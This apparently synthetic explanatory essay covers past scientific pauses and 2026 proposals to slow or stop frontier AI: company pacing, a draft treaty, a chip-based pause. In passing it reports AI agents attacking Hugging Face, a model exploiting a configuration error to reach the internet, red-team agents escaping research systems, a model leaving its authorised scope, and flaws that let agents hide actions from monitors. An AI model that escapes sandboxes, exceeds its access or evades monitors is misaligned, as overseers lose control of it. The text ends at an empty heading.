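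In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should build a mirror bacterium. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it. The viruses and other microbes that limit ordinary bacteria might also be unable to attack it. It could then spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The scientists published a technical report of about 300 pages with the warning so that others could check their reasoning.

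The group included people who had wanted to make mirror cells, such as Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, who had been working towards one and gave up the goal after studying the danger. Their warning is more credible because they were giving up their own research. The group estimated that a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away and asked funders not to support work towards one unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe. They did not ask chemists to stop making mirror molecules.

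Scientists discussed the proposal at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The remaining dispute is over how far short of a living cell researchers should stop. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would help chemists manufacture mirror drugs, but it would also supply one of the hardest missing parts of a mirror bacterium.

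No developer had to abandon a working product, and no country's economy depended on one. Some biologists doubt that a mirror bacterium could find enough food to thrive, but waiting for proof gives up very little while the technology is a decade away. However, the pause has hardly been tested, because it has never stopped anyone from making something they were about to build.

### Which conditions does AI meet?

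The table compares the attempts at restraint with frontier AI. It leaves out Trinity, where nobody stopped.

| Case | Few groups able to do it | Shared belief in stopping | Funders or journals could enforce it | Little money at stake | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Yes | No | Only if all the laboratories agreed | No | Collapsed in three weeks |
| Fission, 1940 | Yes | Yes, because of the war | Yes | Yes | Held until the government took over |
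| Recombinant DNA | Fairly few | Mostly | Yes | Yes, at first | Held for seven months, then became safety rules |
| Gain-of-function, 2014 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Lasted three years for federally funded work |
| Heritable gene editing | No | Yes | No | Less and less | One scientist known to have broken it |
| Mirror life | Yes | Yes, so far | Yes | Mostly | Still untested |
| Frontier AI | Yes | No | No | No | |

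A pause is easier when few groups are involved, but the first attempt to withhold fission results failed even though only two groups were close to the crucial result. Joliot could gain credit and funding by publishing, and he expected to lose both if he waited and someone else did not. In 1974 a biologist who ignored the pause could expect to lose credit and funding, because respected colleagues had called for it. Frontier AI also has few leading developers, but their chief executives disagree about whether anyone should stop, and each company can expect to gain customers and investors if it continues while the others wait.

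An even greater difference is who controls the money. The NIH could pause virus research by withholding grants, whereas frontier AI developers get their money from investors and customers. Governments would have to rely on laws or control the computer chips that developers need.

The scientists who paused recombinant-DNA research were lucky to do so before an industry had formed around it. Stanford applied for a patent on gene cloning in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, the year after Asilomar. Berg later warned that once corporate scientists dominate a field, it is too late for an agreement like the one he organised. That may be too pessimistic, since companies obey laws they dislike, and a government can find a large company more easily than a secretive doctor. But Berg's warning is a good reason to doubt that a letter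 from respected AI researchers would achieve what his did.

Secrecy is also more useful to a company than to a university scientist, who usually has to publish to benefit from a discovery. The Berkeley paper appeared in a journal in 1940, so other physicists noticed it at once. An AI developer can profit from a model it never describes, by using it to write software or to build the next model. Even when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim could see the attack but could not tell whose agents were responsible.

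How well a pause has to work depends on how much harm a single violation could do. He Jiankui's experiment put three children at risk, and others could respond by punishing him and tightening the law. A rule against heritable genome editing can therefore succeed even if someone occasionally breaks it. But if one uncontrolled superintelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, a moratorium that stopped all but one developer might only delay the catastrophe.

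These cases are also a poor sample. They are famous because someone published a letter, called a conference or went to prison. Weart could reconstruct the events of 1939 only from private papers and interviews that became available decades later. If three physicists had privately proposed a pause and their colleagues had dismissed the idea, historians would probably not know about it. Counting only the famous attempts is therefore likely to make pauses look more successful than they are.

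The record must also be missing some successful restraint, because a scientist who quietly drops a dangerous idea leaves no evidence. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised in 1939 that uranium could produce a chain reaction and at first decided to tell nobody. He changed his mind when war broke out and told other physicists. Bostrom and colleagues write that by doing so he started the British bomb project on his own. Weart's account makes that doubtful, because another physicist, George Thomson, had already decided in the spring of 1939 to warn the British government after reading Joliot's paper. Rotblat's silence couldn't have kept the finding secret, because the Paris and Columbia groups both published it.

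## Can AI companies slow down on their own?

Anthropic used to promise to stop training more powerful models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped the promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the new version, it won't pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

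The company's reason was that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. This is a fair worry about a *unilateral pause*, in which one developer or state stops while its rivals continue. But the old promise mattered most in a close race, when a company is most tempted to train a model it can't yet control, and the new policy lets Anthropic continue then. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Anthropic may therefore seldom have a lead it considers significant, and it decides for itself which leads are significant.

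In June Anthropic said it would support another kind of pause, in which several well-funded developers near the frontier, in several countries, agreed to stop on the same terms, according to Fortune (2026). They would also need a credible way to show that they had slowed down, as Scientific American reports. It is reasonable to ask for proof, but making the pause depend on other developers gives each of them something close to a veto. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, calls this a pledge that Anthropic will never have to keep, because one of its rivals will always refuse.

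Amodei writes in his November essay that Anthropic would stop, whatever its rivals did, if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He makes this promise in a parenthesis and doesn't say there what evidence would change his mind.

### What the companies held back in 2026

Both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped or delayed some of their work after the February change, which the publication Transformer had prematurely called *The end of voluntary pauses*. The two stages of training that matter here are *pretraining*, in which a model first learns from vast amounts of text, and *reinforcement learning*, in which it attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing them well.

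| Company | What it held back | When | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of its Mythos model | February to June | About four months |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | August | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Not stated |
| Anthropic | Its riskier training environments and outside cyber tests | August | Several weeks for the environments |
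| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | Shelved |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November to January | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic | General release of some new frontier models | November | Until it can detect misuse better |

OpenAI's August pauses followed the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* and OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Anthropic announced its August measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

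OpenAI paused training in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its research systems, and some of them reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could easily use without its monitors detecting them.

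METR and Redwood Research had separately found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

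Amodei says that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, led to Anthropic's delay. He wanted time to improve the next model's alignment and to protect its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing the frontier to projects such as alignment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

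Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had disclosed in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had put off pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to guard against theft of its weights. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) describes this as a pause in training, but the passage Tech Trenches quotes from the prospectus describes a late start. The two disclosures probably concern the same delay, since the purpose and the stage of training match, although the quoted passage doesn't mention November or January.

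### What Amodei proposes

*Pacing* means slowing development, without stopping it, so that safety work keeps up. Employees of frontier developers published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, and Amodei linked to it when he adopted the phrase in September.

Amodei opposed slowing down in 2023 because he thought the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI development and because a group of agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack made him fear that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He writes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels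 of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment.

His September plan had three steps. Companies would admit independent evaluators, democratic governments and industry would agree on limits, and governments would then seek an understanding with authoritarian states. In November he turned the domestic part into five principles for an American law:

1. Developers would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
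2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would check models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with the same kind of access as employees.
4. A new model would have to wait before it could help build a more capable one.
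5. A government agency would set capability thresholds and could block any model that crossed one without matching safeguards.

The law would cover only developers at or near the frontier. It would mostly set a minimum, leaving states free to go further.

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His second and fifth principles come closer to a pause than that suggests, because a developer that couldn't show its model was safe might have to wait indefinitely. But his plan lets development continue until an official objects to a particular model, whereas a moratorium stops development until somebody meets the conditions for resuming.

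### The waiting period

The fourth principle is meant to keep humans involved in *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors. Amodei writes that no AI system can do this without humans yet but that one may be able to soon. He thinks it would be dangerous for any company to allow it.

After Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it now waits 14 days before using the model for research that would make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.

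How much a wait slows progress depends on how quickly AI could otherwise build its successor. Suppose that each model does all the work on the next one and can start only when its wait is over. The number of new models a year would then be 365 divided by the days needed to build each model plus the days of waiting:

| Time to build each model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
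| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 days | 52.1 | 17.4 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

When each model takes 180 days to build, Anthropic's own rule makes almost no difference. If AI could build a successor in a week, a 90-day wait would reduce the number of generations from 52 a year to fewer than four, which would give people time to study each one. A 14-day wait would still allow 17 generations a year. The real effect would be smaller, because a company could continue its research with older models during the wait.

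A company could also release a series of slightly better models and claim that none of them advanced the frontier, or describe capability research as safety work. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic decides for itself where this line falls, and compares the rule to the written instructions that coding agents sometimes ignore. An evaluator inside the company could log which jobs used the new model, but the company's engineers would still know more about what each job was for.

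The best evidence that a speed limit may soon matter comes from METR's study inside Anthropic, published in November. METR found that, at least on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, so outsiders can't fully check the result. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, some sceptics also attribute the speed-up to the company's rapidly growing spending on computing power.

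In that post, an OpenAI employee speaking for himself accepts that laws should stop AI from controlling the development of its successors. He objects to broader limits on using AI to improve AI, which developers have done for years, because he fears such limits would hold back medicine and economic growth. This is a good objection to a ban on AI-assisted research, but a weaker one to a wait of two or three months that leaves older models available. The wait would affect specialised medical systems only if they counted as frontier models.

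Anthropic's business plan is harder to reconcile with the fourth principle. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the plan centers on "closing the loop", which he equates with recursive self-improvement. He also concludes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. A company could close most of the loop and still keep people in charge, but it would then have a commercial incentive to remove them from the last part. A legal limit on every developer would remove much of that incentive.

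### OpenAI's limit on intelligence

A few hours after Amodei published his November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they propose a limit on how much more intelligent than people a superintelligence may be. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it was far beyond human understanding. The limit could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

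Developers would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. For the first, they would have to show that people could still monitor what the models were doing. Monitoring is already getting harder. Researchers often monitor models by reading the reasoning they write out as they work, but Brockman says newer models may do more of their thinking without writing it down, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

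OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If *pᵢ* is the probability a model gave to the word that actually came next, and the text has *N* words, its perplexity is

*exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)*

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If it gives one in five, its perplexity is 5, so lower is better.

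A model can't easily improve its perplexity score by flattering its examiner. But models read text in chunks that may be longer or shorter than words, and each company divides text differently. If one company's chunks were twice as long as another's, its model would score 100 where an equally good model from the other company scored 10. Companies could correct for this by agreeing on a text and a unit. A more serious weakness is that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted this. It adds that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code.

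Altman and Brockman say OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. They don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. They also give government no particular role, though OpenAI has been more open to regulation elsewhere. In September, Pachocki wrote that voluntary frameworks might have to become mandatory standards (Kumari, 2026, *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*).

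Altman argued in the same month that companies should start without waiting for a law or an exemption from antitrust rules, which restrict agreements between competitors. According to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, OpenAI already writes a *safety case*, an explicit argument that a project is safe enough, before any reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. A company can legally do this alone, but Amodei thinks some forms of a joint limit on the speed of development would need the government's help.

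### The White House Accord

The government's main contribution so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

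Trump called it morally binding, according to NDTV Profit, but no court can enforce it. Amodei welcomes it as a call for steps similar to the embedded evaluators Anthropic had already accepted. Auditors could make a later agreement on speed easier to check, but none of those three measures would oblige a company to delay a training run.

### Could outsiders tell?

People outside Anthropic did not see the original November date and may not see when pretraining starts. Tech Trenches makes this complaint but accepts that something was probably moved, because a company that lies in a prospectus faces legal penalties. The prospectus is therefore decent evidence of a delay but weaker evidence of its length, and Anthropic alone judges when the work is good enough to start.

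OpenAI's September pause was also hard to observe. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but didn't announce this until 23 October, so for three weeks a rival relying on public statements would have believed that the pause was still in effect. Such a delay could matter, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model two firms that would both prefer to stop may race anyway if each learns too slowly what the other is doing. OpenAI itself complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing what standards other developers follow.

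Embedded evaluators could fix much of this. Amodei says they are key to verifying any promise about pace, and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. METR could check Anthropic's computing records to confirm that a training run hadn't begun. But unlike a bank supervisor, METR doesn't work for the state. Anthropic chose to admit it and redacted much of what METR found. Evaluators are of little use to rivals if they aren't allowed to publish evidence that a company broke its promise.

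### What did it cost?

Rival companies kept releasing models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after the first pacing essay, and two more models on 9 November. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a *Washington Post* report that raised doubts about the companies' commitments because of these continued releases.

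These releases show that neither Google nor Anthropic stopped releasing models altogether. They don't show that the pretraining delay was harmless to the companies, because the releases were built on models that had already been pretrained. The harm would appear later, when the next generation arrived late.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial". A delay that long would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over a rival. He puts Chinese developers six to twelve months behind at most, so it would use up between about a ninth and a quarter of that lead. Yet he says an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is only about a ninth of a year. To gain a full year this way, Anthropic would have to fall well behind its American competitors, which is the sort of pause its February policy rules out.

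The delay is also an imperfect test of restraint because Anthropic acted partly to stop thieves from copying a valuable model. A company that cared only about profit might have done the same. OpenAI had similar reasons to stop training after its agents escaped, and paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to work on security. Holding back a finished model costs revenue more directly. Amodei says Anthropic probably lost a significant part of its lead by delaying Mythos for four months, and OpenAI gave up a planned release when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. These two decisions are better evidence that the companies will sometimes accept a loss for safety, though both companies also had reputations to protect.

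Investors seem not to have minded. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the November essay, but index funds also had to buy them that day, so the rise may have had little to do with Amodei. Anthropic could also afford to wait, since it had $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. In the same prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors, and Mowshowitz infers from the document that the company won't do most of the pacing alone.

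### Are they just protecting themselves?

Many critics think the companies want rules that would hurt their competitors more than themselves. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writes that the word "frontier" in Amodei's proposal "functions like a moat". Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that only incumbents can afford the lawyers such rules would require. Le Pogam also argues that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss how to align the officials who would control it.

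A small company far from the frontier would pay nothing under Amodei's plan. One trying to catch up would have to pay for testing and evaluators from a smaller budget than the leader's, but this disadvantage is probably minor compared with the cost of computing power. The waiting period might even help it. If the rule covered only models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's version does, the leader would have to wait while the companies behind it kept working. Le Pogam's point about officials is stronger, since an agency that can block any model could abuse that power. To prevent this, Amodei would require the agency to follow a defined administrative process.

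Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) objects to the evaluators instead, arguing that the organisations likely to do the testing belong to a small movement with close personal and financial ties to Anthropic. The worry about independence isn't limited to Anthropic, since METR has accepted free use of OpenAI's models. Congress could deal with that worry by having a government agency do the testing, which Amodei's plan permits, or by barring testers with financial ties to the companies they test.

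The timing has also attracted suspicion. Amodei's second essay appeared 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and Tech Trenches lists earlier warnings that came close to a product launch or a financing event. This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost anything Amodei published between 22 September and 30 November would have seemed well timed. Anthropic launched models, filed its prospectus and listed its shares during that period, so no day in it was more than 17 days from one of these events.

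Anthropic's private proposals are more informative. In October, *Politico* reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, and the full 37-page text surfaced three days later. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge that there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden state rules on disclosing risks, reporting incidents and outside evaluation.

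Amodei's November principles are much stronger on both points. Either Anthropic changed its position in six weeks, perhaps because of the criticism, or it was asking Congress for less than it told the public was necessary. Soon after the leak, one of its policy staff said the company would revise the language on state laws. Amodei writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. The next bill Anthropic takes to Congress will show how much of his plan it is prepared to lobby for.

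## How would an agreed moratorium on advanced AI work?

Under an agreed moratorium, several developers or states would stop work on advanced AI at the same time, so that none would fall behind by stopping alone. Plans differ in what work they would stop, for how long, and what would end the moratorium.

### The six-month letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training models stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. More than 1,000 researchers and executives, including Elon Musk, signed it. Critics replied that a pause would hold back innovation and help whoever ignored it, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026).

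No lab paused. Companies kept training more advanced models and argued that they would lose money and technical ground if they stopped alone, according to *Апелите за запирање на AI трката досега не дадоа резултати*, an article on the Macedonian news site Denar.mk. In May 2023 Google said it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. In July, more than two months before the six-month pause would have ended, Musk announced his own AI company, xAI. He has since suggested that he joined the race because it would happen without him. Another signatory, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, went on to chair the International AI Safety Report.

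Denar.mk credits appeals like the letter with getting governments to move faster on AI laws, safety summits and state safety institutes. The letter may have helped, but the European Union had been working on its AI Act since 2021.

Even if every lab had complied, the pause could have ended after six months whether or not anyone had learned to control a stronger model. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, supporters and opponents in a debate later that year disagreed about what "pause" meant but broadly agreed on what a successful one would need. Governments would have to ban models above a certain size, monitor advanced chips at home, and refuse to export them to countries that didn't join. Most later plans take this approach.

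### Who would decide that the ban could end?

A pause can also last until a condition is met. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from 2023, would have all developers stop certain work whenever any developer's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants no training of models above GPT-4's level until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control.

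The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably". Tens of thousands of people signed the statement within a few months.

The Statement doesn't name a judge for either condition. To establish a scientific consensus, someone would have to decide which scientists count and how many must agree. Many of the people who know frontier systems best work for the companies that want to build them, so including them would bias the answer, but excluding them would lose much of the expertise. The scientists would also have to agree about a system nobody had been allowed to build. Public support is easier to measure, but Americans might approve of a project that most of the world opposed, and a government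 eager to resume could rely on whichever poll favored it.

The first condition guards against a mistake about the risk, and the second requires consent, which safety research cannot provide. A government would have to keep the ban until both were met.

Scher, whom TVW interviewed, and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty that could put such a ban into practice. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) suggests more specific conditions for lifting the ban. Alignment researchers would need a multi-year record of solving the problems they set out to solve. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would govern the treaty, so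 the two countries with the most to gain from resuming development would have the most say over when to resume.

The table also includes two plans that set a period instead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines one, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The other is the "hardwired pause" of October 2026.

| Proposal | What would stop | For how long | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
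| Open letter, 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The end of the period |
| Coordinated pausing, 2023 | Some work at every developer, after a failed safety test | No fixed term | Adequate safeguards |
| PauseAI, 2024 | Training above GPT-4's level | No fixed term | Safe methods and democratic control |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | No fixed term | Scientific consensus and public support |
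| Draft treaty, 2025 | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Possibly decades | A record of success in alignment, among other things |
| AI Futures Project scenario | Frontier development, once AI reaches the level of top human experts | 2035 to 2040 | An agreed restart |
| Hardwired pause, 2026 | Frontier training, and production of the chips it needs | About ten years | The end of the period, unless cheaper training ends it sooner |

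### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would limit AI training runs by how much computation they use, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as multiplications. It would ban any run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

This ceiling is low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download in early 2025, took about four times as much computing power. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how large a training run would have to be to produce a dangerous system, and because better methods make it possible to train more capable systems with the same computing power every year.

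To enforce the ceiling, inspectors have to know where the chips are. The treaty would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

For a rough calculation, suppose that an H100 performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, about half of its peak speed in the low-precision arithmetic that AI can use. Sixteen of them would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold for the ban, but only a week to reach 10²², the threshold for approval. Anyone with $500,000 could therefore secretly do a run that requires approval. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could reach the ban's threshold in 12 days.

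Governments in the coalition would look for existing chips using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and surprise inspections, and would track new chips from the factory onward. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips, because nobody has yet built reliable devices for monitoring them remotely. The United States and China could each collect their own evidence, so neither would have to trust the other or an international agency.

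The treaty also restricts research. Scher and colleagues call this "normally a bad idea", but they support it here because the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. After three years, inspectors would have to find clusters 27 times smaller to get the same protection. Eventually ordinary home computers would be enough to build dangerous AI, and they think it would be wrong to monitor those even if it were possible. A single good idea can also bring years of progress at once. They cite an estimate that the *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2.

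The ban would cover research that makes general AI more capable or the treaty harder to verify. It would exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Governments would enforce it through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence on the people able to do such research, who probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only methods from an approved list. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had done banned research.

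### Countries that stay out

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but the treaty bound no other country, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They expect most countries to join in return for security and access to AI for permitted uses, once the two largest AI powers have joined.

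The coalition would refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. If a non-member worked towards superintelligence anyway, the coalition's members could impose sanctions and then use "other means" to disrupt the project. Scher discusses possible measures, including destroying infrastructure, in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*

Such a threat may be credible against a small country with one large data centre, but it is much less credible against a country with nuclear weapons, because an attack could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent. The treaty therefore depends on the major nuclear powers joining willingly and on none of them later changing its mind.

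Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. The world would go without useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspectors might leak secrets, and companies and investors would lose money. Governments could also misuse their powers to monitor chips and researchers, although Scher and colleagues think an unrestrained race would concentrate power more. They also accept that leaders might one day have to choose between letting a secret project build superintelligence first and abandoning the treaty to beat it.

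The plan leaves people free to run existing models because those models weren't catastrophically dangerous in 2025, but this exemption may already be out of date. Scher and colleagues say that governments would also have to control how people *use* AI once a model could substantially automate AI research. In its November study, METR attributes most of a doubling in Anthropic's rate of improvement to the company's own AI, which suggests that this point is getting close. *The Closing Window* (2026) sets out a similar regime and adds that, if catastrophically dangerous models existed, inspectors would have to monitor every cluster able to run one, however small.

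### The hardwired pause

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a pause that relies on the design of AI chips. The economist Barry Eichengreen, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, all at the University of California, Berkeley, summarised the proposal in Mint.

Today's AI chips can handle both training and *inference*, which means running a finished model. Under the plan, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and switch to inference-only chips. These would lack some of the operations needed for training, and could block any model that regulators hadn't approved. As the new chips became available, countries would phase out the old ones. People would keep the AI they already had, and the data centres could still earn money.

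One kind of inference-only chip has a particular model built permanently into its circuits. The start-up Taalas has made one that runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, according to AI Central's *Hardwired*. Taalas claims it is 74 times as fast as Nvidia's H200 for each user, but nobody had tested this independently when AI Central wrote. The chip shows that a model can be built into hardware, though frontier models are far larger. Few customers now want a chip tied to a model that will soon be outdated. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday point out that a pause would remove that drawback. But a permanent model would be hard to repair if someone found a dangerous flaw in it, and the companies that owned the approved models could become monopolists.

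The plan works only if nobody can make training chips elsewhere. It relies on these bottlenecks:

- The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. One machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes.
- The German company Zeiss is the only source of the mirrors inside them.
- The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026).
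- Only a few countries supply refined rare earths and high-purity quartz.

*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that governments could halt chip production altogether if they had to, and that nobody today could secretly build a factory capable of making frontier chips. China has tried hardest to make the whole supply chain domestic. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Fithian says China can build the second-best kind of lithography machine but still needs foreign parts. China also controls a chokepoint of its own, since it refines most of the world's rare earths, so each side has something to withhold if the other cheats.

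Researchers who needed training chips could use them in internationally run "scientific preserves", where they would have to declare their work and let others see it.

### Why ten years might be too long

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, probably took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months to train, Fithian told Nautilus. A project that size would be very hard to hide, but it will not always need to be that size. The table shows how many of the same chips could repeat the run in the same time after a pause had begun, depending on how quickly training became more efficient:

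| Gain in training efficiency each year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1.5 times | 29,600 | 13,200 | 1,700 |
| 2 times | 12,500 | 3,100 | 98 |
| 3 times | 3,700 | 410 | 2 |

If efficiency kept improving at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, two chips could do the job by the end of the decade. Efficiency is unlikely to improve that fast during a pause, because researchers would lose the large training runs they need to find out which ideas work at scale. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday accept that the pause could last "a decade or more" only if efficiency gains are slow enough. Adding something like the treaty's limits on research would make the plan safer but harder to accept.

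Hidden chips matter for the same reason. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, writes that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing AI chips. He teaches at the University of Montreal, helped write the report on the hardwired pause and runs a nonprofit that warns about AI. If the world had 20 million AI chips, the missing 0.1% would be 20,000. One owner with all of them could repeat Astra's five-month training in about 25 months, even with no gain in efficiency. Scher and colleagues observe that the danger depends on the number of chips inspectors miss, not their share of the total.

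Repeating Astra's training wouldn't be a catastrophe in itself, because Astra already exists. To cause one, a cheat would have to go well beyond Astra's training, which according to Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. The missing chips would probably also be spread among many owners. If the 99.9% figure is right, it is therefore good enough for the first few years, but it gives less protection each year.

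Neither the plan nor its chips would stop people from drawing stronger abilities from approved models. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes methods that reach frontier abilities without extra training by using more computing power when a model answers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also ran on models that had already been trained, and some inference-only chips could have run them if a regulator had approved those models.

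### What can inspectors see?

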